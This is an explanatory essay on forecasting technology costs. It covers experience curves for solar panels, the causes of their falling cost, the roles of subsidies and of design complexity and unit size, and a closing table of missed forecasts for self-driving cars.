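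Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 technologies. In their version, the yearly change in cost depends on that year's growth in cumulative production, plus a shock. They based the forecasts on the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster would have. Even with this help, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law.

Their formula for solar panels implies a typical error (one standard deviation) of a factor of about 1.5 after 5 years, 1.8 after 10, 2.2 after 15 and 2.5 after 20. The gap in the 15-year calculation, from 2010 to 2025, is therefore unremarkable.

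Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast started from the 2013 price and assumed it would keep falling by about 10% a year. This gives roughly $0.30 per watt for 2023, in 2013 dollars, close to the actual price. But any price between about $0.15 and $0.62 would have been within one standard deviation of the forecast, so the close match is weaker evidence than it looks. They also estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

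### What the curve implies for the energy system

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that use electricity to make hydrogen). It then added up the cost of the whole energy system in three scenarios. Fossil fuels disappear by around 2050 in the fast transition and by around 2070 in the slow one, and they remain dominant in the third scenario.

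The fast transition has the lowest expected cost. Compared with keeping fossil fuels, it saves an expected $12 trillion with future costs discounted at 1.4% a year, and $5 trillion at 5%. These figures exclude any benefit from less climate change. The estimated chance that the fast transition is cheaper is about 80%. The slow transition saves less because the world keeps buying fossil fuels for decades before it benefits from cheap solar power.

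Many energy models have treated decarbonization as an expense, and their cost assumptions help explain why. Way and colleagues looked at 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of a solar installation would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have reduced the cost by 23%, while the actual rate reduced it by 80%.

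The savings depend on the scenarios, because Way and colleagues chose how fast each technology would grow. Their result is a good reason to want a fast transition, but trouble getting permits or grid connections could still prevent one.

### What changed inside the panel

An experience curve gives no reason for the fall in cost. To find the physical causes, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, built a cost model of a standard silicon panel, which engineers call a module. Manufacturers slice blocks of silicon into thin wafers, turn each wafer into a solar cell, and mount the cells behind glass. The cost per watt is, in simplified form,

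(silicon + other materials + factory costs) ÷ (watts per panel × yield)

where yield is the share of production that isn't faulty. The researchers filled in the model for three years.

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel cost per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Silicon price per kg (2015 dollars) | $126 | $36 | $26 |
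| Wafer thickness (thousandths of a mm) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Share of silicon that ends up in wafers | 20% | 36% | 45% |
| Wafer area (cm²) | 90 | 156 | 243 |
| Typical factory output (MW a year) | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% |

Dividing the credit among these changes is tricky because their effects multiply one another. For example, thinner wafers save more money when silicon is expensive. Kavlak and colleagues credit each change by its proportional size, weighted by a typical value, over the period, of the costs it affects. These contributions add up to the whole fall in cost.

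| Cause | Share of the fall, 1980–2001 | Share of the fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% |
| Lower silicon price | 18% | 3% |
| Less silicon per wafer area | 15% | 8% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in factory costs | −5% | 4% |

Efficiency matters so much because it spreads every other cost over more watts. A panel that is twice as efficient produces twice the power with the same glass and frame. Engineers raised efficiency by texturing the surface of the wafers and adding anti-reflective coatings, among other methods. Larger wafers help in a similar way, since assembling 72 large cells takes about as long as assembling 72 small ones.

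Silicon became cheaper partly because the solar industry outgrew its old supply. Panel makers used to buy material that the chip industry had rejected. Around 2006, they began to need more silicon than chip makers did. After a period of very high prices, silicon producers built new plants.

Larger factories were a minor cause of falling panel costs before 2001 and the largest cause afterwards. In the model, doubling a factory's output cuts the labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment cost per panel by 17%. The typical factory made about 41 times as many panels a year in 2012 as in 2001, enough to cut those costs by nearly two-thirds.

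So the curve stayed fairly smooth while the causes behind it changed. Some of those causes are now almost used up. For example, a factory with a 95% yield can gain at most another 5 percentage points. Further cost reductions depend on engineers finding new savings as old ones run out. They have done this for decades, but there is no guarantee that they will continue to.

Kavlak and colleagues also sorted the changes by the kind of activity that produced them. Public and private research and development contributed most over the whole period, and after 2001 economies of scale were nearly as important. Learning by doing, meaning small improvements from repeated routine work, contributed much less, even though the experience curve is also called the learning curve. The sorting required judgement, since a better yield may come from practice or from research, but the ranking held when the researchers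 tried other reasonable assignments.

*Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) traced individual innovations over five decades and found that some of solar's improvements came from steady advances in other industries, especially semiconductors and electronics.

### From German tariffs to Chinese factories

In the early 2000s, solar power was too expensive for most people to buy without a subsidy. Germany provided one through feed-in tariffs, which guaranteed panel owners a fixed price, well above the market rate, for the electricity they fed into the grid. Because households and investors could count on a return, manufacturers could count on enough customers to make larger factories worth building, and these lowered the price of panels. Each euro of subsidy then paid for more panels, and more countries could afford to subsidize them.

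Much of the new manufacturing went to China. According to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*, local governments at first supported the factories without a plan from the central government, and until the 2009 financial crisis the factories mostly made panels for export. When European governments then withdrew their subsidies, the factories lost many of their customers, and the loop could easily have broken. The central government created a market at home to rescue an industry that had become too large to abandon.

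*Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the Chinese subsidies mattered, using data from 2004 to 2020. Different cities subsidized solar at different times, so the paper compares each of them with a weighted mix of other cities that had been on a similar path beforehand. It estimates that the city subsidies explain 40% to 50% of the changes in solar innovation, prices and revenues. An earlier version of the paper found that subsidies for production and innovation worked better than subsidies for buyers.

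That last estimate is less certain than the comparison between cities. All cities face much the same world price for panels, so comparing them can't directly show how the subsidies affected that price. The researchers had to use an economic model to estimate the effect.

Germany's subsidy was large enough to change the whole market, whereas a single city that pays its residents to install panels may mostly be helping factories somewhere else. The weak result for buyers' subsidies therefore doesn't mean that Germany wasted its money. Gerarden (2018), in *Demanding Innovation*, points out that buyers' subsidies raise sales at the current cost and may also give manufacturers a reason to bring the cost down. Kavlak and colleagues attribute a large share of the fall in panel costs to policies that expanded the market. Their figure rests partly on an assumption, because they could not separate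 private from public research and counted half of the total as a response to the market.

Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that China accounts for only about 0.05% of the fall in solar costs. Solar electricity is about 10,000 times cheaper than in 1957, and most of that fall came before Chinese panels reached the world market. They credit China with making it about five times cheaper since 2006, and divide 5 by 10,000 to get 0.05%.

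This calculation is misleading because costs fell multiplicatively. The shares should be measured in logarithms, so that every halving counts the same. On that scale, a fivefold drop accounts for about 17% of the fall since 1957 and 70% of the tenfold fall since 2006. The later period also matters more for the energy system, because solar went from an expensive niche to one of the cheapest sources of power. Still, Baumgärtner and Farmer are right that costs had been falling for half a century before China joined in.

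China's rise may also have held back innovation. ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) argues that cheap, subsidized panels undermined promising alternatives to the standard design. *The Power of Industrial Policy* (Gentile, Hémous and Marullaz, 2025) reports preliminary evidence from firms' patent data that the added Chinese competition had a negative effect on innovation. This could be true even though the subsidies increased innovation in Chinese cities. If so, the world got cheap silicon panels sooner but may have lost a better technology, though nobody can say how good it would have been.

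### Does more production cause lower costs?

All of this assumes that production drives costs down. But cheaper panels also attract more buyers, and that alone could produce something that looks just like Wright's law. Way and colleagues explain the problem with a model based on work by the economist William Nordhaus. Cost depends on both cumulative production and time:

C = C₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

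Here b is the true effect of production, and a is the rate at which costs would fall anyway. Yearly sales Q depend on the price and on everything else that makes demand grow:

Q = D₀ × C^(−ε) × e^(dt)

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%, and d is the growth in demand from other causes, such as subsidies. If everything grows steadily, a researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will measure an exponent of

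(a + bd) ÷ (aε + d).

This equals b only if a is zero. Suppose production has no effect on cost, so b is zero, and costs fall by themselves at a rate of 0.10 a year. If ε is 2 and demand grows at 0.10 a year for other reasons, production grows at 0.30 a year, and the measured exponent is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 0.33. The researcher would report a learning rate of 21%, close to the usual figure for solar panels, even though production had no effect on cost.

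Milk is an example of how far off a measured learning rate can be. In Lafond and colleagues' data, American milk production improved by about 2% a year while cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year. Taken literally, the fitted exponent of 2.6 means that doubling cumulative production would cut the cost of milk by 83%. Dairy farming is much more likely to have improved for other reasons. Lafond and colleagues also mention studies that found technologies improving rapidly before anyone had produced them in quantity.

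The best evidence that increasing production lowers costs comes from the Second World War. The American government ordered tanks and aircraft because it needed them to win, whatever they cost, so falling costs can't explain the rise in production. Output also rose steeply and then dropped as the war ended, which makes the effect of production much easier to separate from the effect of time. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) used a very large set of wartime data and found that growing production experience and a general trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. A summary from INET Oxford concludes that governments can lower the cost of important technologies by stimulating demand.

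If the same split applied to solar panels, the true exponent would be about 0.19 instead of 0.38. Doubling cumulative production ahead of schedule would then cut the cost by about 12%, not 23%. But the even split is only a rough guide, because solar panels differ from tanks and the war also changed research, management and the workforce.

The physical evidence also suggests that both explanations are partly right. The savings from large factories depended on demand, because nobody builds a 1,000-megawatt factory for a 100-megawatt market. But techniques borrowed from the chip industry would have improved even if nobody had bought a solar panel. So a subsidy for buyers probably lowers costs, but by less than a fitted experience curve implies. How much each explanation contributed matters little for forecasting the price, as long as production keeps growing at its usual rate.

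### Solar electricity in 2050

Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 2050, in 2020 dollars. They use the levelized cost, which is the average cost of each unit of electricity over a plant's life:

levelized cost = (I × R + O) ÷ Y

I is the cost of building the plant, R is the share of that cost the owner must pay lenders and investors each year, O is the yearly running cost, and Y is the yearly output. In 2022, the averages across countries were $985 per kilowatt to build, 8% of that per year for capital and 1% for upkeep, and a yearly output of 1.2 MWh per kilowatt, which gives about $74 per MWh.

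The forecast assumes that average sunshine and the average cost of capital will change little, so nearly all of the fall has to come from cheaper construction. With the other averages unchanged, a complete solar plant would have to cost about $107 per kilowatt to reach a cost of $8, but in 2023 the panels alone cost $260 per kilowatt.

Large new solar plants produced power for about $60 per MWh in 2020. Reaching $8 by 2050 would require a fall of 6.5% a year, which is slower than past progress. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that panel costs and balance-of-system costs have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. The balance-of-system trend is more doubtful. Farmer and Lafond wrote in 2015 that these costs had recently fallen more slowly than panel prices, and Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues also describe the trend as more modest. If balance-of-system costs stopped falling, they would soon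 limit how far the total could fall, which is what Baumgärtner and Farmer expect for wind.

The cost of materials could also limit how far panel prices fall, though past predictions of such a limit have done badly. Materials other than silicon rose from 32% of a panel's cost in 1980 to 51% in 2012, and Way and colleagues note that mineral prices have not fallen over the long term. Even so, a whole panel in 2023 cost less than half of what these materials alone had cost in 2012, because manufacturers used less of them and got more power from each panel.

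The $8 forecast uses Moore's law. Under Wright's law, costs would fall more slowly once solar's growth slowed, as it eventually must. Baumgärtner and Farmer repeated the forecast with Wright's law and the transition scenarios from Way and colleagues, and got $12 to $15 per MWh. They consider the difference small compared with the uncertainty. In the fast transition, Way and colleagues' 95% range for 2050 runs from about $2 to $40. None of these figures includes the cost of storing power for the night.

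Even the $12 to $15 figure depends on the world replacing fossil fuels. If the world instead added a constant 600 GW of solar a year, roughly the 2025 figure, it would have about 17,800 GW by 2050, only 2.7 doublings from now. Lafond and colleagues' estimates imply that panel costs would then fall by half under Wright's law and by 95% under Moore's. A long plateau in annual installations would be bad for the climate, but it would finally show which law is more accurate.

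## Which technologies get cheaper quickly and which do not

Experience curves don't explain why some technologies improve faster than others. Solar panels have a learning rate of about 20%, while nuclear power has had a negative one, meaning later plants cost more than earlier ones. If differences in design account for part of this gap, forecasters could estimate a technology's learning rate before they have decades of cost data.

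### How connections between parts slow improvement

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) treats innovation as trial and error. In the model, a technology consists of parts, each with its own cost. An engineer picks a part at random and tries a new version, which forces changes to every part that depends on it. The costs of all these parts change at random, and the engineer keeps the changes only if their combined cost falls.

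Cost reductions are much harder to find when that group is large. Suppose a new version of a part can cost anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that engineers have already brought each part down to 0.1. If a part affects nothing else, a new version has a 1 in 10 chance of being cheaper. If it affects two others, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which has a chance of 0.3³ ÷ 6, or about 1 in 220. Once every part's cost has halved to 0.05, the chances are 1 in 20 and about 1 in 1,800. Each halving of cost makes the next improvement half as likely for the independent part and one-eighth as likely for the group of three.

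In the long run, the total cost falls in proportion to m^(−α), where m is the number of attempts and

α = 1 ÷ (d* × γ).

The exponent α corresponds to b in Wright's law, as long as the number of attempts grows in proportion to cumulative production. The parameter γ is the difficulty of improving a single part. It equals 1 in the example above, and a higher value makes very cheap versions rarer. The parameter d* is the design complexity. If every part affects the same number of parts, counting itself, d* is that number.

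With γ at 1, two designs compare as follows.

| | d* = 3 | d* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent α | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Learning rate | 21% | 7% |
| Increase in attempts needed to halve the cost | 8 times | 512 times |
| Cost left after ten doublings | 10% | 46% |

Real designs are less uniform, and one hard-to-improve part can slow the progress of the whole design. A part's cost can fall when engineers change that part or another one that affects it. The easiest such change is the one that disturbs the fewest parts. McNerney and colleagues count how many parts each part's easiest change disturbs, and call the highest count d*. For example, if one part's easiest change disturbs two parts and another's disturbs four, d* is 4. The part with the highest count improves slowest and eventually makes up most of the cost. In their simulations, a design with one such bottleneck improved in rare, large jumps,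 while a design with several equally slow parts improved more steadily.

The long-run rate of improvement depends on how a technology's parts affect each other, not on how many parts it has. This suggests that engineers can speed up progress by designing parts they can change separately.

The model is hard to test because nobody can directly measure γ, the difficulty of improving a part. A learning rate of 21% fits a design complexity of 3 with easy parts, but it also fits a design complexity of 1 with parts that are three times as hard to improve. The model also assumes that engineers guess at random, which real engineers don't do, and it leaves out the times they redesign the whole product to remove connections between parts.

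*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) tested the main prediction on 27 technologies, whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. The study took about 100 of the most-cited patents for each technology and counted six words, such as "prevent" and "undesirable", that often signal trouble between parts. Technologies whose patents used fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation was 0.56, so the word count accounts for about 31% of the variation. In 20 random subsets of the technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. The measure is crude, though. CT scanners had the lowest count even though they are complex machines.

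### Complexity and customization

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, add a second characteristic, the need for customization. They rate each technology on two three-level scales, giving a grid of nine boxes. In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with Roberts, they explain the levels with examples.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
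| Design complexity | solar panel, LED lamp | car, wind turbine | nuclear plant, combined-cycle gas plant |
| Need for customization | solar panel | rooftop solar system | biomass plant, renovation of a building's outer shell |

Schmidt suggests judging complexity by asking what else has to change when an engineer upgrades one component. A phone will work with a bigger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart unless the engineer also strengthens other parts. Technologies also differ in how much customization they need. Biomass plants all burn plant material to make steam, but the design of each depends on the fuel available nearby.

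Malhotra and Schmidt expect the fastest learning in technologies that rate low on both complexity and customization, and the slowest in those that rate high on either. This is partly because complex, customized projects are large and few. An engineer who finds a better way to build a reactor has to wait for the next reactor to try it, and that one may be in a country with different safety rules. France and South Korea lowered some of their nuclear costs with centralized, continuous programmes, but those costs fell less than solar's.

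To get cheaper quickly, a simple product also needs a manufacturing process with plenty of room for improvement. Schmidt's example is the stone axe, which takes about five steps to make and leaves little to improve. A solar panel is simple too, but making one takes hundreds of steps, and manufacturers can try improvements at each step.

The grid is useful when a technology has no cost history. Schmidt told Roberts that most studies of direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, had used solar's learning rate of 20% to 25%. He thinks the grid is too coarse to separate 12% from 15%, but that a modeller can use it to choose something like 10% instead of 20%. After ten doublings, the cost is more than three times as high at 10% as at 20%.

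### Why small units help

The 605 GW of solar installed in 2025 equals about 1.2 billion panels of 500 watts each, while the same capacity in nuclear power would be about 600 large reactors. The larger number of units does not in itself give solar an advantage on an experience curve, because the curve is based on doublings, and going from 300 to 600 reactors is as much a doubling as going from 600 million to 1.2 billion panels.

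Making units larger can also lower costs. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects* describes an imaginary technology whose cost falls as fast with size as with repetition. Building a thousand 1-megawatt units brings the cost down from $100 to $6 per kilowatt. Going straight to 125-megawatt units instead cuts it to $14, and building eight of them brings it to the same $6. In practice, larger plants account for almost three-quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970, according to *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020).

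But small units have a big advantage early on. The first ten doublings take a technology from one unit to about a thousand. A thousand solar panels have a capacity of half a megawatt, which a single wealthy customer could buy. A thousand large reactors would have a capacity of about 1,000 GW, more than twice that of all the reactors now operating.

Wilson and colleagues also find that the learning rate itself tends to be higher for small units. Unit size accounts for 33% of the variation in learning rates across their energy technologies. The figure is the same when they measure experience by units built instead of total capacity, to exclude the savings from building larger units. Unit cost accounts for 22% of the variation in how long a technology took to grow from 1% to 50% of its market. In data on 350 power projects, larger nuclear, hydro and thermal plants tended to have worse cost overruns,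 while larger solar and wind farms tended to have smaller ones.

These effects are moderate, and small unit size probably doesn't explain all of them. Among technologies that consumers and businesses use directly, unit cost accounts for 77% of the variation in the number of component parts. Cheap products are therefore mostly simple, which makes it hard to separate the benefits of low cost from those of simplicity. Wilson and colleagues also acknowledge that simple comparisons leave out other causes, such as profitability. Cars are an exception to the pattern, because they are fairly small units but spread very slowly, since they needed new roads and differently organized towns.

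### Hardware and soft costs

The owner of a solar plant pays for panels, inverters, mounting frames and wiring, and for soft costs such as permits, design and labour. Soft costs now make up 35% to 64% of the total, according to MIT News' *To improve solar and other clean energy tech, look beyond hardware*.

Two groups of researchers seem to disagree about whether this side of the business has improved. In *Mechanisms of hardware and soft technology evolution*, Klemun, Kavlak and colleagues (2023) credit better soft technology with only 10% to 15% of the fall in the cost of solar systems between 1980 and 2017. Soft technology means the way people and institutions do the work, including how long a permit takes and how quickly a crew installs a panel. But Baumgärtner and Farmer find that balance-of-system costs fell by 12% a year, as fast as panel costs. Their global data for balance-of-system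 costs begin in 2000.

The two findings are mostly compatible, partly because balance-of-system costs include a lot of hardware. MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels* lists mounting systems, inverters and wiring, all of which can become cheaper even if permits and labour don't.

The other reason is that Baumgärtner and Farmer measure which costs fell, while Klemun and colleagues ask what made them fall. Suppose an installer charges $60 to mount a panel. If the panel produces 200 watts, mounting costs $0.30 per watt. If a more efficient panel of the same size produces 400 watts, the cost drops to $0.15 per watt, although the crew works no faster. Baumgärtner and Farmer would record this as a fall in balance-of-system cost, while Klemun and colleagues would attribute it to the panel's higher efficiency.

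Solar panels doubled in efficiency between 1980 and 2017. This reduced the cost of a whole system by 17%, and about 40% of that saving came through lower soft costs. Klemun and colleagues find that hardware improvements caused nearly 80% of the fall in deployment costs, according to HKUST's *Why soft technology matters for the clean energy transition* (2023).

Researchers disagree about whether cost differences between countries last. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's model, the gap between a country's balance-of-system costs and the world average shrinks by about 15% a year, so a country with costs at twice the average would be only about 15% above it after ten years. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that countries learn from one another. Klemun and colleagues, however, find that countries with costly procedures in the past still have them, and that soft innovations rarely cross borders. Soft costs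 in Germany are about half those in the United States.

Both could be partly right if prices for inverters and frames converge while permits stay expensive. But Baumgärtner and Farmer's model assumes that every country moves towards the same average, so it can't represent a country that stays expensive permanently. Errors in the national data would also make convergence look faster than it is, because a figure that is unusually high because of an error is usually followed by a more normal one. Klemun and colleagues' result is the more direct evidence on permits and labour.

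Forecasters should therefore be careful about extending the 12% trend. In 2023 the rest of the plant typically cost $300 to $900 per kilowatt, more than the panels. Much of the past saving on installation came from more efficient panels. But physics limits an ordinary silicon cell to about 29% efficiency, so today's panels can't double their efficiency again without new materials. Further savings will have to come from other equipment or faster work. Lena Neij and Gregory Nemet argue that the necessary learning is local and that governments need policies to encourage it, according to a summary of their article by IIIEE, an institute at Lund University.

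### Wind turbines improved, but wind farms less so

In 1980 wind power was more than ten times cheaper than solar power, but Baumgärtner and Farmer find that wind is now slightly more expensive on average. Turbines became about 4% cheaper a year. The cost of the rest of the plant, including foundations, cables and installation, has not fallen over the long term.

Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that the two trends have the same cause. Manufacturers made turbines cheaper per kilowatt largely by making them bigger, and bigger turbines are harder to transport and install. Builders probably learned from experience, but the extra difficulty offset the savings. Solar panels stayed roughly the same size, so installers could keep repeating the same job.

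If part of a technology's cost doesn't fall, it limits how far the total can fall. An average wind farm cost $1,440 per kilowatt in 2022. Suppose the turbine made up half of that and gets 4% cheaper each year, while the other half stays the same. After 25 years the turbine would cost about $260 instead of $720, but the whole farm would still cost about $980, a fall of only 32%. If both halves fell at solar's rate of 12% a year, the farm would cost about $60. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore forecast that wind power will cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never fall below about $35.

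Slower progress also made wind costs easier to forecast. When Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 energy models, the scenarios' wind costs fell on both sides of their median forecast. For solar, 85% of the scenarios had costs above the median forecast, mostly because the modellers had started from outdated prices.

### Five other forecasts

Batteries, electric cars, nuclear power, carbon capture and hydrogen provide a rough test of the explanation. The figures come from the National Research Council, which advises the American government; OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); the IEA; and the European Commission. Those for carbon capture and hydrogen were goals, not predictions.

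| Technology | Forecast or goal | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery packs | National Research Council, 2010: about 35% cheaper by 2020 | 89% cheaper | cost about 6 times too high |
| Electric cars | OPEC, 2015: 46 million on the road by 2040 | 58 million by the end of 2024 | about 16 years too late |
| Nuclear power | IAEA, mid-1970s: 3,600 to 5,000 GW by 2000 | about 350 GW | at least 10 times too high |
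| Carbon capture | IEA, 2009: 100 large projects by 2020 | fewer than 30 | more than 3 times too high |
| Green hydrogen | European Commission, 2020: 6 GW of electrolysers in the EU by 2024 | less than 0.5 GW | more than 12 times too high |

Batteries fit the explanation well. A battery pack contains many small, nearly identical cells, which factories make in a long series of steps. The average pack price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher of the research company BloombergNEF. That is a fall of about 16% a year. The company's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes the latest drop to excess factory capacity, strong competition and a switch to a cheaper battery chemistry.

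Even technologies that get cheaper quickly can become more expensive in some years. At the end of 2025, BloombergNEF expected battery pack prices to fall by 3% in 2026, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026) reports that they instead rose by 5%, to $117 per kilowatt-hour, though they are still 92% below the 2010 level after inflation. Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, cites strong demand for grid storage and disruptions to trade. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) reports that prices rose by 23% for grid storage but only 2% for electric cars, and that North American buyers pay 65% more than Chinese buyers. None of this suggests that manufacturers have become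 less able to make batteries cheaply.

Electric cars beat OPEC's forecast largely because their most expensive part, the battery, got cheaper quickly, even though the rest of the car is moderately complex. Earlier plans for electric cars were too optimistic because batteries were still expensive. In 2011 the American government set a goal of a million electric cars on the road by 2015, but the country had only about 400,000 by then.

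Nuclear power also fits this pattern. At the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the builders expected two new reactors to cost $14 billion and open in 2016 and 2017. They opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion. Safety rules also became stricter over the decades, which weakens this evidence because later reactors were partly a different and more demanding product.

Carbon capture plants remove carbon dioxide from the exhaust of power stations and factories, and each one has to suit its site. Malhotra told Roberts that studies had found little learning from one project to the next. But companies may have built so few plants mainly because captured carbon dioxide has hardly any buyers, rather than because the plants are complex. Most projects therefore depend on governments to pay for them or require them.

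Flue gas desulphurization, an older technology that removes sulphur from coal plant exhaust, supports this reading. In Wilson and colleagues' data it has a negative learning rate, like nuclear power. Yet it spread faster than any other power technology relative to the size of the economy, according to *Diffusion of flue gas desulfurization reveals barriers and opportunities for carbon capture*. Wilson and colleagues attribute its spread to strong policy and institutional support. A low learning rate is a good reason to expect high costs, but not necessarily slow deployment.

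Green hydrogen does not fit this explanation well. Manufacturers can build electrolysers from small, repeated units, much as they build batteries, and Way and colleagues group electrolysers with solar panels and batteries as technologies whose costs fall quickly as production grows. Europe still missed its goal. A complete hydrogen plant also needs compressors, power equipment, a grid connection and a lot of cheap electricity, and its product competes with cheaper hydrogen from natural gas. The explanation fits if we rate the whole plant instead of the electrolyser, but that choice is easy to make once the result is known.

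### Buyers at every price

Solar panels also had the advantage of finding buyers even when they were very expensive. In the late 1950s, they powered satellites, for which the alternatives were worse at almost any price. As panels became cheaper, companies bought them for remote telephone stations and lights on offshore platforms, and panels later went into pocket calculators and onto houses far from the grid. Germany's subsidies helped fill the large gap between these customers and ordinary households. Lithium-ion batteries followed a similar path, from video cameras to laptops and phones, and then to cars and the grid.

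Each fall in the price of solar panels brought in new customers, and their purchases paid for part of the next improvement. A driverless taxi service doesn't have this advantage, because its main saving comes all at once. Suppose a taxi company pays a driver $20 an hour, and its automated car needs the driver to step in every 100 miles. Engineers then improve the car until it needs help only every 10,000 miles. If that is still not safe enough, the driver has to stay and the company saves nothing. It saves the full $20 an hour once the car is safe enough to run without a driver.

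Customers therefore can't pay for much of the development. Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and the public could not ride in its cars without a driver until 2020, so investors had to fund more than a decade of work. Depending on investors for that long makes it more tempting to announce early dates. Reactors have a milder version of the problem, because they earn nothing until they are finished, while a solar farm can start selling power when its first rows of panels are ready.

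Driver-assistance features are a counterexample, because they are useful long before a car can drive itself. Car makers have sold cruise control that keeps a safe distance since the 1990s, and millions of drivers now pay for systems that also steer. These sales have lowered the price of cameras, radar and computer chips that driverless cars need. If full automation were just a better version of driver assistance, self-driving cars would have had buyers at every stage, as solar panels did.

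But drivers pay for assistance because it makes driving easier, while a taxi company needs a car that works without a driver. Improving assistance doesn't reliably lead to such a car. People may even supervise the system less well as it improves. Google tested a motorway assistance system on its employees and dropped it after finding some of them asleep or looking at their phones. Sales of assistance systems therefore fund cheaper hardware and the collection of driving data, but much of the safety work has no paying customer.

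The threshold is also lower in some places than in others. Waymo could start earning fares once its car was safe in some suburbs of Phoenix, even if it wasn't yet safe everywhere. A company can therefore expand one area at a time, though it still has to pay for all the development before the first area opens.

### The danger of choosing cases afterwards

Solar power and self-driving cars are extreme cases, so comparing them is bound to turn up differences, some of which may have had nothing to do with the outcomes. Adding five more cases helps less than one might expect.

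An irrelevant characteristic can, by chance, separate the two technologies that beat their forecasts from the three that fell short. If each technology has a one-half probability of having the characteristic, it will match the split perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in 16. A researcher who tries ten such characteristics has a 48% chance of finding at least one perfect match. Size, complexity, customization, number of buyers and dependence on policy are already five candidates, and hydrogen fits some of them only after an adjustment.

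Researchers can also choose how much of a system to rate. A solar panel is a standardized product, but a rooftop system needs some customization, so solar looks ideal for rapid cost reduction if they rate the panel alone and more ordinary if they rate the whole installation. Malhotra and Schmidt also built their grid from published learning rates in 2020, when they could already see that solar had done well and nuclear power had not.

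The larger samples are better evidence because the researchers didn't choose them to illustrate this contrast. In those samples, unit size or connections between parts account for only a fifth to a third of the variation, but that is enough for a forecaster to adjust a learning rate up or down. Like the tests of forecasting methods, these samples probably leave out many failures.

A fairer test is a prediction about a technology whose costs nobody knows yet. Several companies want to build small nuclear reactors in factories, which Schmidt says would ideally move nuclear power towards the centre of the grid. These reactors should then have a better learning rate than large reactors but a worse one than solar panels. One early American project ended in 2023, after the expected price of its electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The project failed to reach a good starting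 price, but it provides little evidence about learning because the company never built the reactors. Measuring the learning rate will require building dozens of reactors of the same design.

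## How forecasts for self-driving cars missed

Most of the well-known forecasts for self-driving cars were company targets, and managers have reason to set early dates for those. A few came from politicians. The table lists nine forecasts, quoted where the exact promise matters.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project, March 2015 | His 11-year-old son would not get a driving licence; his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | late 2019 | The first driverless service open to the public began in October 2020, in suburbs of Phoenix |
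| Anthony Foxx, US transport secretary, September 2015 | Driverless cars in use all over the world | 2025 | Services in parts of some cities, mostly in the United States and China |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" in a ride service | 2021 | No service; Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of the ride company Lyft, September 2016 | Autonomous cars would provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | September 2021 | They provided almost none |
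| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise would launch "at scale in dense urban environments" | 2019 | Cruise first charged for driverless rides in June 2022, at night in part of San Francisco; GM gave up the business in 2024 |
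| Philip Hammond, British finance minister, November 2017 | Driverless cars on British roads | 2021 | Waymo still had no permit for London in mid-September 2026 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars, enough for a million trips a day | 2022 | About 1,500 Jaguars in May 2025 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "One million robo-taxis" | end of 2020 | None |

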